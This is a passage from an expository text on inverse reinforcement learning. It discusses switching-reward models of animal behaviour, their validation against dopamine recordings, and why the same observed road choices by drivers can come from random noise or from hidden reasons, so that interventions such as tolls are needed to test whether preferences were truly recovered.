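In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) infer such changes from behaviour. They note that earlier researchers had fitted a single reward to pigeons, seabirds, worms and rats. Their method, SWIRL, assumes that an animal moves between several hidden modes, each with its own reward. The chance of changing mode depends on the current mode and the animal's location, so a mouse standing next to a water port can lose interest in water after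 drinking. Within a mode, the reward and the policy can also depend on the last few states.

Fitting SWIRL alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability of each mode at each moment, given the current rewards. The second updates the rewards by maximum likelihood, using soft value iteration as in MaxEnt IRL. Earlier switching models are special cases of SWIRL. Ke, Wu and colleagues found that SWIRL outperformed models without history dependence on two sets of animal recordings.

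If a fixed reward already has a weight for every state and action, most of a switching model's held-out gain over it should belong to the history part. The switching model's held-out score must be the probability of the recording summed over all possible sequences of modes. If a researcher first used the whole recording to decide when the mouse was thirsty, the mouse's later behaviour would help predict its earlier behaviour and inflate the gain.

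Better prediction doesn't show that the animal has several rewards. When each action leads deterministically to a different state, SWIRL without history dependence reduces to a standard model that switches between patterns of movement and has no rewards. Ke, Wu and colleagues say that one of their two animal experiments has this structure. Calling the patterns "goals" is then an interpretation, and the likelihood can't favour it over a description without rewards.

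*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, a 2025 paper, lets the weights of a linear reward vary continuously over time. It checks the recovered rewards by plotting them in discrete environments. In a simulated gridworld, the plots can be compared with the known rewards, but for real mice in a maze, they can show only whether the recovered rewards are plausible.

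Brain recordings provide a more independent check. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with mice that explored an arena without explicit rewards. The researchers divided the behaviour into ten types, such as grooming and sniffing, and treated the choice of the next one as the action. The average rewards they inferred had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine, which carries signals related to reward. The behaviour alone therefore contained some information about the brain signal, which is encouraging. But a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variance, and dopamine is an imperfect measure of what a mouse wants.

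### Noise or hidden reasons

Because MCE IRL is equivalent to the economists' model, two different kinds of driver can have exactly the same policy. One chooses at random, with probabilities that favour better roads, and the other always takes the best road for reasons the researcher can't see. Their policies match if those reasons are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution.

Suppose each driver takes road A 60% of the time and road B 40%, so the fitted reward is 0 for A and $-0.405$ for B. A navigation app now sends both drivers along A every time. The driver who chooses at random gains 0.162 per trip on average, because they no longer take the worse road by mistake. The driver with hidden reasons loses 0.511 per trip on average, because B was better on the days they chose it. Ziebart and colleagues proposed route recommendation as one use of the taxi model, but the app could not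 distinguish these two kinds of driver from their choices, however much data it had.

Other hidden reasons lead to different behaviour once something changes. Suppose a third driver takes B only on the 40% of days when they have an important errand there. Their choices look the same as before. If the city then introduces a toll on B worth one unit of reward, the fitted model predicts that they will use B on 20% of days, but they will still use it on 40%.

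*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews the evidence on travel and reaches similar conclusions. It lists six possible explanations for someone avoiding a tolled road: sensitivity to the price, a school deadline, no access to a vehicle, incomplete information, a gap in the GPS record, or congestion caused by others. A sufficiently flexible reward can absorb all six. In models of daily activities, an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare.

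Held-out trips on the same network test how well a method predicts under existing conditions. Tran and colleagues argue that testing whether a method has recovered preferences requires an intervention, such as a new toll or a closed road, or data simulated from known preferences. They found little evidence from actual interventions or from transfer to other networks. A toll would reveal the driver with the errand, but the other two would still respond identically.
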